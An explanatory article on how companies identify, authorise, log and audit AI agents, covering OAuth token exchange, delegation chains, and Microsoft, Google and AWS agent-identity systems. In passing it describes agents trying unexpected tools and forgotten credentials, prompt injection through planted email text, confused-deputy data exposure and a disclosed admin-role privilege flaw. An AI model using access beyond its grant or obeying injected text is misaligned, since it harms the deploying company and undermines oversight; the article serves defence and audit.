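# Who monitors and audits AI agents in companies: identity, permissions, records and responsibility

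## What is an enterprise AI agent, and why is it hard to tell who acted?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. An enterprise AI agent does this inside a company's systems. It reads email and files, changes records in databases and calls other software, often with nobody watching each step. Companies use agents to process invoices, answer customers, write software and sort security alerts. The agents work through accounts and permissions that companies designed for people and simpler programs, so the records may not show whether a person or an agent did something, or on whose behalf.

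Definitions of an AI agent vary in strictness. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 commercial products, includes a product only if it can work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its surroundings and adapt to new tasks. It excludes products built for a single trade. The broader NIST definition is more useful here because a tool that handles only invoices would fail the Index's test but could still misdirect a company's money.

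### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model that takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program that runs around it. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as "search mailbox" or "look up supplier". The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next tool. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. The program, not the model, logs in to other systems, using whatever credentials the company has given it, and those systems can usually identify the caller only by those credentials.

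A conventional invoice script also opens a mailbox and writes to a database, but a programmer fixed its steps in advance, so a reader can mostly work out what it did from the code. An agent's code contains little more than the loop. The model picks the tools and their order, and its choices depend on the text in front of it and partly on chance. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a credential can confirm which agent is calling but not what it will do next. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, adds that agents may try several routes to a goal, including tools nobody expected them to use and forgotten credentials they find along the way.

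Many enterprise products combine the two kinds of software. They are workflow builders, in which a person lays out fixed steps on a screen and a model decides what happens inside some of them.

### Maria's invoices

Suppose Maria, an accounts clerk, asks an agent to process the morning's supplier invoices. The agent reads the email, finds an invoice for £8,400 from a paper merchant, and looks up the merchant in the finance system. The bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file, so the agent asks a second agent to check the bank details. The second agent replies that they are fine, and the first drafts a payment. A manager approves it along with thirty others. Five weeks later the merchant calls to ask why it hasn't been paid.

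Software much like this is already on sale. The Payables Agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software, monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices. It matches each one to a supplier by registration number or by name and address, and if that fails, it uses an AI search of past transactions. It then drafts a purchase invoice. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it never posts an invoice without human approval, and it must also ask before it creates a new supplier. An arriving email starts the agent, so there may be no person like Maria who asked it to act. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products they studied have agents that start on an event such as a new email and run without any human involvement.

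Before Maria's finance system accepts a draft payment, it must establish who is asking and what they may do. Identification is the claim about who is asking ("maria"). Authentication checks that the claim is true, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines what the requester may do; Maria may draft payments but not approve them. The system makes these decisions about principals, which are any parties, human or software, that a computer system can recognise and grant access to. Maria is a principal, but the agent is one only if somebody has set it up that way.

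Authentication and authorization are separate checks. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning which person gave it that authority.

Programs usually send a token with each request rather than a password. A token is a short digital credential that shows who the program acts for and what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a widely used internet standard, describes how a program requests a token from an identity service. The program can ask for particular scopes, which are named permissions such as "read invoices" or "draft payments", and the service normally states how long the token will last, for example 30 minutes. Many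 tokens work for anyone who obtains them. A valid token therefore proves that somebody granted the access, but it is much weaker evidence of who is using it.

A service account is an account for software. Companies have long used service accounts for programs with fixed behaviour, such as a nightly job that imports bank statements. Several programs often share one account.

### Four log entries for one payment

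When the draft payment arrives, the finance system writes a line to its log. The line depends on how the company connected the agent.

| How the agent connects | Entry in the finance log | Person or agent? | Which agent? | On whose behalf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's login | `maria created draft payment 4471` | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Maria, whether or not she knew |
| Shared service account | `svc-finance created draft payment 4471` | Probably software | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
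| The agent's own identity | `invoice-agent created draft payment 4471` | Agent | invoice-agent | Cannot tell |
| Own identity, with recorded delegation | `invoice-agent, for maria, created draft payment 4471` | Agent | invoice-agent | Maria |

If an agent uses Maria's login, the entry is the same as the one she would have produced by typing. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the receiving system treats the agent as Maria within the rights that the token covers. A token can at least be limited in scope and time, which is not true of a password that has been handed over. NIST reports that giving agents personal and work credentials has become common. Much the same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. The company loses non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever did something cannot credibly deny it later. A clerk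 who drafted a fraudulent payment by hand could blame the agent, and an honest clerk could not prove that the agent did it. The identity service that issued the token might have recorded the impersonation, but the standard does not require it to.

If the action is recorded under a shared service account, the record no longer points to Maria, but it doesn't identify who acted either. The name svc-finance could mean the agent, the bank-statement import or a reporting tool. Google Cloud advises its customers to create a dedicated service account for each application, partly because of permissions. It explains that if several programs share an account, the company must either give the account every permission that any of them needs, which is too much for the others, or accept that some of them may stop working.

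Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes an invented case similar to Maria's. A team in a hurry puts a purchasing agent on an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's spending rules and supplier bank details that had been changed. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which gives a clear account of events on its own. The shortcut is common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys (fixed secret codes that work for whoever holds them), while 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right.

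An agent identity is an account or cryptographic identifier that belongs to one agent and is not shared with a person or another program. For example, Microsoft's Payables Agent has its own user account, and Business Central attributes everything the agent does to that account. When an incoming email triggers an agent, this record may be complete, because no particular person asked for the work. Jones and colleagues treat a principal acting on its own behalf as separate from both impersonation and delegation. But five clerks may be allowed to give Maria's agent work, and the agent's name alone does not show which of them did.

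The name "invoice-agent" is also ambiguous. Flanagan reports that participants at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, discussed how loosely existing practice separates a piece of software from one running copy of it. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent as configured, and the process running on a particular machine. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. If the company rewrote the agent's instructions in the five weeks before the merchant called, the name in the log would stay the same even though the agent had changed.

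The fullest of the four entries records delegation. It shows that Maria gave the agent authority to act for her, and the token names her as the subject and the agent as the actor. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a May 2026 test in which an agent identity sent an email with the subject line "Here is your invoice" to an outside address on behalf of a user. Microsoft's audit log named both the agent and the user in the same entry, which is far more information than the first three arrangements provide.

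Even so, Graeber needed three logs to reconstruct the event. The first identified the agent only by a long string of letters and digits, and showed a network address that belonged to Microsoft. The second gave the address the request actually came from, and the third gave the agent's name, Agent001. No field explicitly recorded that the agent had acted on the user's behalf, so Graeber had to infer it from a combination of two values. A record of delegation shows whose credentials and authority were behind an action, but not who or what decided to take it. In this case the request came from PowerShell, a command-line tool, and the entries don't show whether a model decided to send the email or a person typed the command.

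Maria's agent also called a second agent. The kind of token Jones and colleagues define can record a chain of actors. But the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token, so one product's record of the chain may not be usable in another. The user's intention is even harder to record. Another draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), observes that existing audit mechanisms often record isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or what the user wanted. Even the best entry in the table shows only that Maria let the agent draft payments, not whether she wanted this payment to this account. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to tie an agent's actions back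 to a human authorization, and their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing.

### Inspectability, monitoring and audit

People use these three words loosely, and a company can do well on one and badly on the others.

Inspectability is how far someone other than the agent can establish what the agent did, for whom, with what authority and on what information. The finance log shows, at best, what the agent did and for whom, and gives only indirect evidence of its authority. An investigator can't tell from the four entries why the payment went to a new bank account without also seeing the invoice email and the second agent's answer, as the first agent received them.

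An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a record of what it did. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that even a confident explanation of a transaction is worth very little in a dispute, because the other side will first want to see who authorised the transaction and within what limits. When someone asks a model "why did you accept these bank details?", it also writes new text rather than reading out its earlier computation. That text may be accurate, but somebody still has to check it against records that the agent did not write.

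Monitoring means watching agents as they run to notice and stop problems. In Maria's company, it might be an alert that fires whenever a draft payment uses a bank account less than a week old. Monitoring depends on tools that can recognise agents. According to Microsoft, its identity system, Entra, files agent activity under existing categories. Some appears as application events, some as events of service principals (the identities under which applications run) and some as user events, with a separate field to mark that an agent was involved. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules do not recognise the new values in that field. A company could therefore collect every agent sign-in and still have no alert that detects them.

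In an audit, someone who does not run the agent examines whether its stated controls exist and work. Maria's manager, who reviews the agent's drafts every morning, is monitoring it. An auditor might take sixty payments to changed bank accounts and test whether the details were properly checked before each approval. The auditor needs records that are kept beyond the working day, which a live dashboard may not provide.

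### Three companies with partial views

The records that would settle Maria's case are unlikely to be in one place, because several companies may be involved. The model developer trains the model. The platform vendor sells the software that companies use to build, run or manage agents. The deployer uses the agent in its own business, and here that is Maria's employer. One firm can hold two of these roles. For example, OpenAI makes both the model and the surrounding program of its ChatGPT Agent. In enterprise products, the roles are more often split between firms. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, regardless of who sells them.

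The developer knows how it trained and tested the model and, depending on where the model runs, may receive the text of each call, but it cannot see the merchant's entry in the supplier file. The deployer can check the supplier file and the finance log and talk to Maria, but it cannot examine how the model works internally. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with an enterprise builder as a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it, and say that neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributed.

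In the Payables Agent, for example, the high-level instructions sit in the agent's code, where Microsoft says users cannot see them. A deployer can therefore list everything it permitted the agent to do but cannot read Microsoft's instructions to it. Microsoft stores the prompts and responses for 20 days, and its staff can look at them only as part of a support request. If Maria's employer used this product, the merchant who called after five weeks would have called about two weeks too late for anyone to consult the prompts and responses.

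## How does an agent get an identity of its own?

Someone has to create an account named `invoice-agent` before that name can appear in a finance log, and the agent needs a way to prove that it is the one using the account. People can use passwords, phones and fingerprints to prove who they are, but a program has only what is in its files and the environment it runs in, and anyone who copies a password from a file can use it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each sell a system that deals with this problem. The systems differ most in where they keep the secret that serves as proof.

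### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Many companies manage staff logins through Microsoft Entra, which gives each customer a separate directory called a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds agents to that directory. Microsoft defines an agent identity as a special kind of service principal. It has an ID number and a display name but no password or key of its own. The agent identity blueprint, a template for all agents of one kind, holds those credentials.

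If Maria's employer used Entra for its invoice agents, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A developer creates a blueprint called "Invoice Agent" and gives it a credential, such as a cryptographic key.
2. The company's software uses that credential to create agent identities from the blueprint, perhaps one for the London office and one for Leeds.
3. When the London agent needs the finance system, its software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the London agent. Entra returns a token that is good only for requesting another token.
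4. The software trades it for a token in the London agent's name and sends that to the finance system.

*Entra Agent ID* (2026), an analysis by the security company Datadog's Security Labs, describes the two exchanges in steps 3 and 4. These exchanges let the finance system identify the London agent as the caller without receiving the key.

An administrator can stop all agents of one kind together by disabling the blueprint they share, which, according to Microsoft, prevents their identities from authenticating. An administrator can also disable a single agent and leave the rest running. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that disabling agent identities may cause some product features to fail quietly. If a company blocks agent identities, its teams may build agents on ordinary application accounts, which are harder to tell apart from other software.

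A software vendor can also publish one blueprint to many customers. Each customer gets agent identities that exist only in its own tenant, but the vendor keeps the credential. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that disabling a shared blueprint everywhere can break agents in other companies' tenants. Datadog Security Labs points out that an attacker who gained control of the blueprint could act as any of those agents. A customer's own precautions therefore don't fully protect the agents in its tenant. For a company's own agents, Microsoft advises using separate blueprints for separate environments, so that one stolen credential doesn't give access to all of them.

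Some systems, such as mailboxes and Teams channels, accept only users. For these, a company can give the agent a second, linked account, which Microsoft calls the agent's user account. It has its own ID and can have its own mailbox. According to Microsoft, it cannot have a password, and nobody can move it to a different agent. Microsoft advises against using an ordinary employee account because security checks such as a prompt on a phone would fail, and the routines that remove access when staff change jobs might cut the agent off by mistake.

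The linked account can still gain access that a company intended for people. Entra lets companies define dynamic groups, which add every user who matches a rule. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports that Microsoft has clarified that these rules also apply to agents' user accounts. A rule that covers everyone in the finance department could therefore give an agent the department's files and software licences without the group's owner noticing. A Microsoft FAQ had told administrators that dynamic rules could not target these accounts, so some may never have checked. The FAQ also explains that the linked user account remains after a company deletes the agent identity. The account can no longer authenticate, but the directory does not show it as disabled.

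Not every agent in a tenant has an agent identity. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, could register them as ordinary applications. Microsoft began moving those agents to agent identities automatically in September 2026.

### Google Cloud Agent Identity

Google Cloud assigns each agent its own SPIFFE identifier and X.509 certificate when a company deploys it on a supported hosting service.

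SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for identifying running software. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. The first part names the trust domain, meaning the authority that vouches for the identity, and the rest names the software. In Google's version, the trust domain usually contains the customer's organization number, and the rest gives the project, the location and the ID of the cloud resource that hosts the agent.

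A new program has no password yet, so an identity service uses attestation to decide which name to give it. This means checking facts about the program that the surrounding infrastructure can confirm. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that SPIRE, software that implements the standard, checks both the machine and the program before it issues a credential. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the checks can cover the program's operating-system account, a fingerprint of its packaged code and details of the cloud machine. A rogue program on the same machine would fail these checks, so it could not get the invoice agent's credential just by requesting it.

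The X.509 certificate, the kind secure websites use to prove their addresses, links the agent's name to a public key. Google's system holds the matching private key for the agent. Only the private key can produce the agent's signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Each certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.

Google also binds the agent's access tokens to this certificate. Google Cloud accepts a bound token only over a mutual TLS connection, in which both ends prove who they are, and the caller must prove that it holds the private key. If an attacker found one of the invoice agent's tokens in a log file, they could use an ordinary token from their own computer, but a request with a bound token would fail because they don't have the key.

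If the agent's calls go through Google's gateway, the secure connection ends there, so Google needs another way to check the agent beyond it. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The system creates one proof when the agent first gets its identity and another at the gateway, and Google checks that the same private key produced both.

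Binding does not cover everything. A customer can turn off enforcement, for example to let agents share tokens. Some outside services accept only an ordinary API key. An attacker who takes over the running agent does not need to steal a token, because the agent's own requests pass the check.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore, a platform for running agents. AWS calls an agent's identity a workload identity, where a workload is any running software. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains that AgentCore creates this identity automatically when a customer deploys an agent on its hosting service. For an agent that runs elsewhere, the customer can create the identity by hand and choose its name.

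In AgentCore, an agent's identity is an entry in a directory, with a name, a unique AWS identifier and the dates it was created and last updated. When the agent runs, it gets a workload access token, which represents both the agent and the user it is working for. The agent presents this token to get credentials for other systems. AgentCore keeps those credentials in a separate store.

The system an agent connects to may never receive the agent's workload identity. An agent reaches AWS's own services through a role, which is a named set of permissions in AWS's general access system. It reaches outside services with a token or API key from the store. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* defines agent identities as a way for agents to authenticate as themselves rather than impersonate users. The same guide describes an impersonation flow, in which the receiving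 system grants or denies access based on whatever credentials the agent was given. A deployer must check each connection to know whether the finance log will show the agent or Maria.

### How many agents share one identity?

| | Entra Agent ID | Google Agent Identity | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the identity | Service principal made from a blueprint | SPIFFE identifier tied to the hosting resource | Named entry in a directory |
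| What proves it | A credential on the blueprint | The agent's own certificate and private key | A workload access token from AgentCore |
| What one identity normally covers | One agent with a distinct job, including all its copies | One deployed agent | One deployed agent |
| Where it stops | One customer's tenant | One organization's trust domain | One AWS account and region |

Microsoft says copies of the same agent do not need separate identities. If forty copies of a company's invoice agent share one identity and one copy changes a supplier's bank details, the company will need another label, such as a number for each run, to tell which copy did it.

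Entra also supports short-lived identities, which software creates at the start of a task and deletes at the end. This keeps tasks separate in the log and prevents anyone from using an identity after its task is over. But an investigator may later find the ID number of a deleted identity, so the company has to keep its own record of which task each identity belonged to.

If a company deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name and code, Google gives the replacement a new identifier and none of the old permissions. This is a sensible precaution, since a new agent can't inherit access by reusing an old name. The old grants have no effect, but they stay in the company's access policies until someone removes them. An auditor who searches the log for only the new identifier will miss everything the earlier agent did.

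### Agents that work across company and cloud boundaries

A company may run its invoice agent on Google Cloud and its finance system on Microsoft Azure. Azure does not recognize the agent's Google identity until someone links the two platforms. Microsoft has published a design in which a Google-hosted agent calls a budgeting service on Azure. The request goes through only if two separate identity checks succeed.

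On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents on other vendors' platforms would automatically receive Entra agent identities once a customer connects those platforms to Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. The platforms include Salesforce, Amazon AgentCore, Google Vertex AI, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI, SAP and ServiceNow. The feature is in preview, its capabilities vary by platform, and Microsoft expects to complete the rollout in December. Customers do not have to change their agents' code.

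A single list of identities is an improvement for a company with agents on five platforms. Microsoft says administrators will be able to apply supported security policies to these agents and revoke their access. How much control this gives depends on which identity an agent uses for a particular call. An agent on Google Cloud that reads a Google database with its Google certificate doesn't need Entra for that call, so disabling its Entra identity would not necessarily stop it.

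Okta, another identity vendor, makes this distinction in its product. Okta's *Secure an Imported Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Agent* explains that an agent imported from AWS first appears as "Staged". Administrators can see it in Okta's registry, but it can't use Okta to reach anything until a developer does more work on the AWS side.

### What a valid identity leaves open

All these systems check the program that makes a request. Otsuka and colleagues argue that current methods authenticate the container but not the model inside it, the instructions the company gave the model or the intention behind the next tool call.

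For the invoice agent, attestation can confirm a fingerprint of its packaged code. But the fingerprint stays the same if a developer replaces the model that the code calls over the internet, or if someone rewrites instructions that the agent loads from a database. An attacker can also mislead the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in an email or document so that the model treats it as an instruction. The agent would then request the wrong payment with a valid certificate.

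Several proposals would attach more information to an agent's identifier. One already in use is the Agent Card, part of Google's A2A standard for communication between agents. The card is a short file in which the operator lists the agent's name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign it, which lets others check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. But Otsuka and colleagues note that no independent party confirms that the contents are true.

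The same paper describes a stricter approach, in which the identity document includes a fingerprint calculated from the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and software version. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity. A company that has the parameters could confirm which model is running, but a company that rents a model from its developer usually doesn't have them. Frequent updates would also require frequent new identities, and the fingerprint would not reveal whether an email had misled the agent.

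*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session with one user. Each ID would have an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance, and the system code would change whenever the underlying model did. The attributes could include a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a record of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

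Those links could help Maria's employer. If the invoice agent had started the agent that checked the bank details, the second agent's ID would point back to the first, and an investigator could follow the connection even if the two ran on different platforms. Chan and colleagues contrast this with API tokens, which usually identify a user or device and can't track the same agent across services.

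Their paper also describes what would make such an ID trustworthy. Nobody should be able to alter it in transit, forge one in another organization's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and existing standards can help with all three. The recipient must still trust whoever wrote the ID, and even an honest author can provide wrong or outdated information. The paper gives the example of OpenAI, which released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the model's system card since the first release.

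Another objection is that people could get around the IDs by lending one to another agent, or by copying the text of one session into another so that the two aren't linked. People who run an agent on their own computers have no hosting company to issue an ID. If investigators relied too heavily on IDs, an attacker who used somebody else's could get an innocent person accused. Detailed IDs could also expose what users do, or let companies rank users and refuse service to some. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited trials, in areas such as financial transactions, and says that services should still admit agents without IDs.

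*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves many of these points as research questions, including when an ID should lead to the user's name and how to stop attackers from using IDs to pick targets. The privacy objection is weaker inside a single company, which already knows its employees and can decide what its own agents must disclose. Stale information is just as serious a problem there, because somebody has to update the record every time the agent changes.

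*AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, and its working prototype shows that an identity record is simple to build. Each record holds the agent's name and type, the base model and version, the responsible human operator and the agent's published work. A similar record for `invoice-agent` would show an auditor which model the company believed it was using. The auditor would need a further check to establish that this model drafted the payment.

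### When the identity system is the weak point

The powers given to an identity system's administrators can also be a risk. Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator for people who manage agents' identities, and its documentation limited the role to objects related to agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by Silverfort, which sells identity-security software, reports that someone with only this role could take over service principals unrelated to agents, including ones with powerful rights over the whole tenant. In a demonstration, Silverfort's test user took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role, one of the most powerful in Entra.

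Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour later that month and had completed the fix by 9 April. The role can no longer change who owns service principals unrelated to agents.

Silverfort thinks the problem came from how Microsoft built the system. Agent identities are a type of service principal, and a permission meant for them seems to have applied to older types as well. Entra's administration screen also did not mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, so a company might have assigned it without enough care. Microsoft said it would correct the marking too.

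The finding is evidence of a risk, not of actual harm, because few companies were using the role at the time. But the conditions for harm were common. About 99% of the customer tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100. Silverfort advises companies to set an alert for any change in a service principal's ownership, because such changes can look like routine administration.

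## How are permissions given to an agent, limited and withdrawn?

After the finance system identifies `invoice-agent` as the caller, it still has to determine what the agent may do and on whose behalf. The usual tool for this is OAuth, a family of internet standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

Suppose Maria connects the agent to her mailbox for the first time. The agent's software sends her browser to the mail provider's authorization server, which issues tokens. She signs in there and sees the permissions (scopes) the agent requests, such as reading messages. If she agrees, the server sends a short-lived code back through her browser, and the software exchanges it for an access token. The software never handles her password, and the mail provider can refuse any request outside the scopes she approved.

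Maria has to be at her browser for this. An agent that also needs access to the finance system and the supplier file would have to interrupt her for each. Token exchange avoids these interruptions by letting a program trade one token for another.

### A token for the invoice agent

Maria has already signed in to her employer's systems, so the agent's software holds a token that shows this. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, it can get access to the finance system as follows:

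1. The software sends the authorization server Maria's token, called the subject token, and the agent's own, called the actor token.
2. It names the finance system as the destination and asks for two scopes, one for reading invoices and one for drafting payments.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a field called `may_act` that names the agent as an eligible actor.
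4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.draft",
  "exp": 1793611800
}
```

Each field is a claim, a statement that the server asserts is true. The claims give the issuer (`iss`), the system that should accept the token (`aud`, for audience), the subject, the actor, the scopes and the expiry time. The expiry time is given in seconds from the start of 1970, and here it means 09:30 on 2 November 2026. If the agent presented the token to the payroll system, payroll should reject it because the token is meant for a different system. If the agent tried to approve its own draft, the finance system should refuse because the token has no scope for approvals.

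The token grants less access than Maria has but more than her request needs. She wanted the agent to process one morning's invoices, but `payments.draft` lets it draft a payment of any size to anyone until 09:30. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives a similar example. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system turns this into general permission to send mail. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

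Configuration also affects whether the authorization server issues a token that names both parties. If the software sends Maria's token without an actor token, the result is impersonation.

### When the agent calls a second agent

The invoice agent asks another agent, `bank-check`, to look at the changed bank details, and `bank-check` needs to read the supplier file. It exchanges the token it received for a new one:

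```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.example.com",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bank-check",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "exp": 1793611800
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the actor nested inside it is the previous one. Maria's authority passed to the invoice agent and then to `bank-check`.

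Jones and colleagues require the supplier system to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding on access. They call earlier actors "informational only". The system can therefore consider Maria, `bank-check`, the scope and the expiry time, but not the invoice agent. If the company discovered at 09:10 that an attacker controlled the invoice agent, the supplier system would break the standard if it rejected a token because `invoice-agent` appeared further down the chain. The authorization server could still refuse to issue new tokens.

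The nested names can help an investigator if the chain is complete. The IETF draft *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) notes that token exchange has no standardized way to preserve and validate the path across a series of exchanges. It proposes six profiles, or agreed ways of using the standard, that would do this and define when a system may rely on the earlier actors.

### The confused deputy

A program with wide access becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks that access gets the program to use it for them. Suppose the invoice agent can read the whole finance database, and a warehouse employee asks it about a colleague's bonus. The request reaches the database from the agent's account, which has permission to read payroll, so the database returns the figure. Nobody has stolen a password or broken a rule that the database enforces.

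An agent that uses one shared account for all its users can show them data they aren't allowed to see. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a chat agent that serves a sales and a finance department, each of which may see only its own records. If the agent uses one account that can read everything, its code must filter every query by department. A bug in the filter, or a message that manipulates the agent, could then expose the full dataset.

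Giving the agent Maria's full token partly fixes this, because the database can then apply Maria's limits. But the agent gets all of Maria's access when it only needs to draft a few payments. If it forwards the token to `bank-check`, and `bank-check` forwards it to an outside tool, each of them can act as Maria on any system that accepts the token, and every log will record the activity under Maria's name. With an exchanged token, the finance system can apply both Maria's permissions and the narrower scopes, and it can identify which agent is calling.

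### AgentCore's credential store and exchange

AgentCore keeps credentials in a separate store that AWS calls the token vault. *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings in a user's Google calendar. After the user signs in to a web application, the agent uses its workload access token to ask AgentCore for a Google token. The first time, the user also has to sign in to Google and consent. AgentCore stores the resulting token under both the agent's ID and the user's ID, so only that agent can fetch it, and only while working for that user.

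After that, the agent can get the Google token from the vault without asking again. AWS presents this as a way to reduce consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. One approval can also last a long time, because the vault can hold refresh tokens, which can be exchanged for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Anyone reviewing what an agent can reach therefore needs to check both the vault and the agent's account.

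On 30 April 2026, AWS announced another method in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). An agent can exchange the user's token for a narrower one for a single service, without showing the user another consent screen. According to the announcement, the new token carries the identities of both the user and the agent.

AWS's worked example, which connects an agent to Salesforce, appears to do less than that. It sets the actor token to "None", and without an actor token the standard allows only impersonation. It also leaves the list of requested scopes empty and relies on Salesforce's sharing rules to limit what the agent can read. Those rules should stop the agent from seeing records that the user can't see, but Salesforce's log may name only the user, so a deployer who copies the example should check the log.

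The same guide describes stricter controls for a database. The agent's own role has no access to the records. For each request, the agent presents the user's signed identity token and receives credentials that last 15 minutes and open only the records of that user's department. Document searches are less protected, because the agent's code adds the department filter itself. AWS suggests separate document stores for companies that need stronger isolation.

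### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents connect to tools and data sources through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the agent's software connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 version of the standard, sets out how a server should check permissions using OAuth. These checks are optional. A server that runs as a local process on the same machine as the agent should not use them and should instead take its credentials from the environment it runs in. An auditor therefore can't assume that an MCP connection has OAuth protection.

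Where a server does use the specification, the client must say which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for other servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass on a token it has received, which rules out the forwarding of Maria's token described above. A supplier-lookup tool that has to query a credit agency needs a separate token for that. Binding a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it.

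The Model Context Protocol specification also lets an agent start with few permissions and add more. When a token lacks a required scope, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that combines the scopes it already had with the missing ones. Permissions can therefore accumulate, and by the end of a long task the agent may hold every permission it needed at any point. If a server doesn't state which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for all the scopes the server lists as supported. That list is meant to be minimal, so if it includes too many scopes, the resulting tokens will be too broad.

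The July version of MCP mainly refined these rules. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says this version introduced no fundamentally new authorization concepts. Descope, an identity vendor, reports that this version made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension, which gives a company's own identity provider a role in governing access.

### Narrow permissions for unpredictable work

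Least privilege means that a program has only the permissions its task requires. This is hard to apply to an agent, because different ways of doing the same task need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records locally. The other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task can be done with fewer. They suggest that an agent should look for a plan that works within its existing permissions before it asks for more.

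A company can keep grants small by issuing them for single actions. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a signed token that names one agent, one action and one resource, with a maximum number of calls and an expiry time. A gateway checks these before the action runs. The invoice agent might get a token to draft one payment to the paper merchant before 09:30. However, a person or program must decide which tokens to issue, and a task with many steps needs many of them.

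Short token lifetimes limit the damage if someone steals a token or the company withdraws a grant, but a fast agent can still do a lot before its token expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) describes the possible damage as proportional to the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. At ten operations a second, an agent with a five-minute token could carry out 3,000 operations. A limit on the number of operations gives the same protection at any speed. In the paper's 120 simulated runs, such limits cut unauthorized operations 120-fold in a customer-records scenario and 184-fold in one with anomalous behaviour. These ratios depend on the simulated speeds, lifetimes and limits, so a company shouldn't expect the same figures. The limits would also cause delays, because agents must return for new permission more often.

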